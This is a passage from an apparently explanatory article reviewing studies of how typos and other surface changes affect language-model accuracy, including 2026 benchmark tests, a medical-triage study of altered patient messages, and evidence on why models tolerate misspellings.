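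The typos can also look less natural than ordinary typing mistakes, because the search can damage the same word more than once, as when "jerky" becomes "jer kg". Gan and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because the altered questions share most of their content with the originals, but a person might still notice them.

### Tests from 2026

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these tests with results for ordinary typos. Zhu and colleagues put typos in 10% of the words in four sets of 100 questions. Neighbouring-key errors lowered average accuracy by 8.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 9.3 points for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points. Its largest losses were 23 points each, from neighbouring-key errors in a test of plausible continuations and from swapped characters in school maths.

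Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. Their evidence is weak. Each test had 100 questions, so chance could explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4 also scored lower on clean questions with extended reasoning than without it. This is unusual for tasks such as maths and may indicate a problem with the test, such as replies in the wrong format. Some of the errors added to the maths questions may also have changed numbers.

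The loss of 9.3 points isn't directly comparable with the 3% that the same model lost in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, because the two tests used different questions. The 9.3-point loss is probably larger partly because hitting a wrong key can destroy some of the information in the text, whereas a systematic rearrangement keeps all of it.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with a typo every two, three or four words. All three did worse, but by different amounts, perhaps enough to change their ranking. GPT-4.1 nano began several replies with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked only for the letter of an answer, so the typos changed its behaviour even where it still chose the right letter.

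*LANTERN* (2026) tested smaller or older open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi and Mistral families and found no clear relation between size and robustness. On a test of reasoning about stories, typos lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better with typos, probably by chance.

Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions raised its scores but didn't make it more tolerant of typos. With forty typos per hundred words, the accuracy of the instruction-trained Gemma models on school maths fell from about 48% to 33%. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss of accuracy either.

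As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested how flagship models released after GPT-5.4 handle typos, or to have searched for typos that reduce GPT-5.4's accuracy. Older results can't show how these tests would turn out, because newer models are not reliably more tolerant of typos. GPT-4 was far better than its rivals at reading scrambled text in 2023, but GPT-5.4 lost slightly more accuracy to typos than GPT-4o did.

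### Patients' messages

Some health services use language models to sort patients' messages and draft replies. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether medically irrelevant changes to a message affect the advice models give. They ran GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit.

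Each message appeared in its original form and in nine altered ones. Some alterations changed the spelling or layout, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or capitals. The typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little computer experience. Other alterations made the wording anxious or dramatic, or changed the patient's stated gender. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether the replies advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get further care, such as a laboratory test.

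Language models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore asked for three replies to each message and subtracted the rate at which advice varied for the unaltered message. The table gives results for the question of whether to manage at home, in percentage points above that background rate.

| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
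|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos clearly made the advice on whether to see a clinician less consistent, changing it by 3.1 points more than the background rate. They also moved the advice towards not going by 1.9 points overall, but this shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians had supplied an answer.

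MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that all nine alterations increased suggestions to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, that range covers changes in home-care advice in either direction. The claim that typos make models send patients home therefore goes well beyond the evidence. There is better evidence that dramatic wording and extra spaces have this effect.

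Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which shows why consistency needs its own test. Suppose ten patients need a doctor, and a model correctly sends five of them to one and wrongly keeps the other five at home. If typos make it swap the two groups, its accuracy stays the same, but all ten patients get different advice, and the five now kept at home may come to harm.

In a separate test on 1,333 exam-style cases, typos lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on how the models received the information. But capitals, exclamation marks and a change of gender lowered it by similar amounts, so the drop may reflect a general sensitivity to altered text more than a difficulty with misspellings.

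Comparisons with doctors are limited. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or style of language changed. This finding doesn't show how the two respond to typos alone.

### Causes of tolerance

Broken tokens can't fully explain the harm that typos do, although they are the usual explanation and the one Zhu and colleagues favour. GPT-4 restored text in which nearly every word had split into unfamiliar pieces, so a model can learn to put such pieces together. H-Net, which has no subword tokens to break, lost as much accuracy from missing letters as a comparable subword model. Zhu and colleagues' corrector also repaired most of the damaged words without significantly improving the answers.

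The best evidence for an effect of training data comes from an experiment by Cao and colleagues that varied only the training text. They trained three copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on simple Wikipedia articles. One copy was trained on normal text, another on text with some words completely scrambled, and the third on words with two neighbouring letters swapped after the first letter, much like ordinary typing errors.

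Training on normal text generally made little difference. The copy trained on scrambled words improved on all the tests and restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon, which is about fourteen times as large. The copy trained on swaps did about as well at restoring words whose outer letters had stayed in place. Training on mild errors can therefore prepare a model for heavier ones. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 acquired its ability in the same way, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and Cao and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of model size.

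Zhao and colleagues also think models handle familiar errors better, because they did better with MulTypo's errors than with random edits. On school maths with seventy typos per hundred words, Gemma scored 38.8% with MulTypo and 12.0% with random edits. But it scored only 16.4% with the Wikipedia errors, which ought to be the most familiar. Since MulTypo doesn't change numbers and some Wikipedia edits replace whole words, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

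Context also helps. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the answers to questions about a dialogue from the numbers inside each layer of Llama 2. When 20% or 50% of the words were scrambled, larger versions of Llama 2 could make better use of the intact words around them. When all the words were scrambled, even the version with 70 billion parameters largely failed, and its layers behaved much as they did when random letters replaced the words. But scrambling more words also left less intact context, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more damage from the effect of less context. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2025 study by Wang and others, which found that the form of a scrambled word mattered more than its context.

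Context helps least where a text has little redundancy. A reader can often follow a story without every word, but misreading one "each" or "more" in a maths problem can change the answer. Even GPT-4 had more trouble with arithmetic questions about scrambled dialogues than with other kinds of question, although the numerals were intact.
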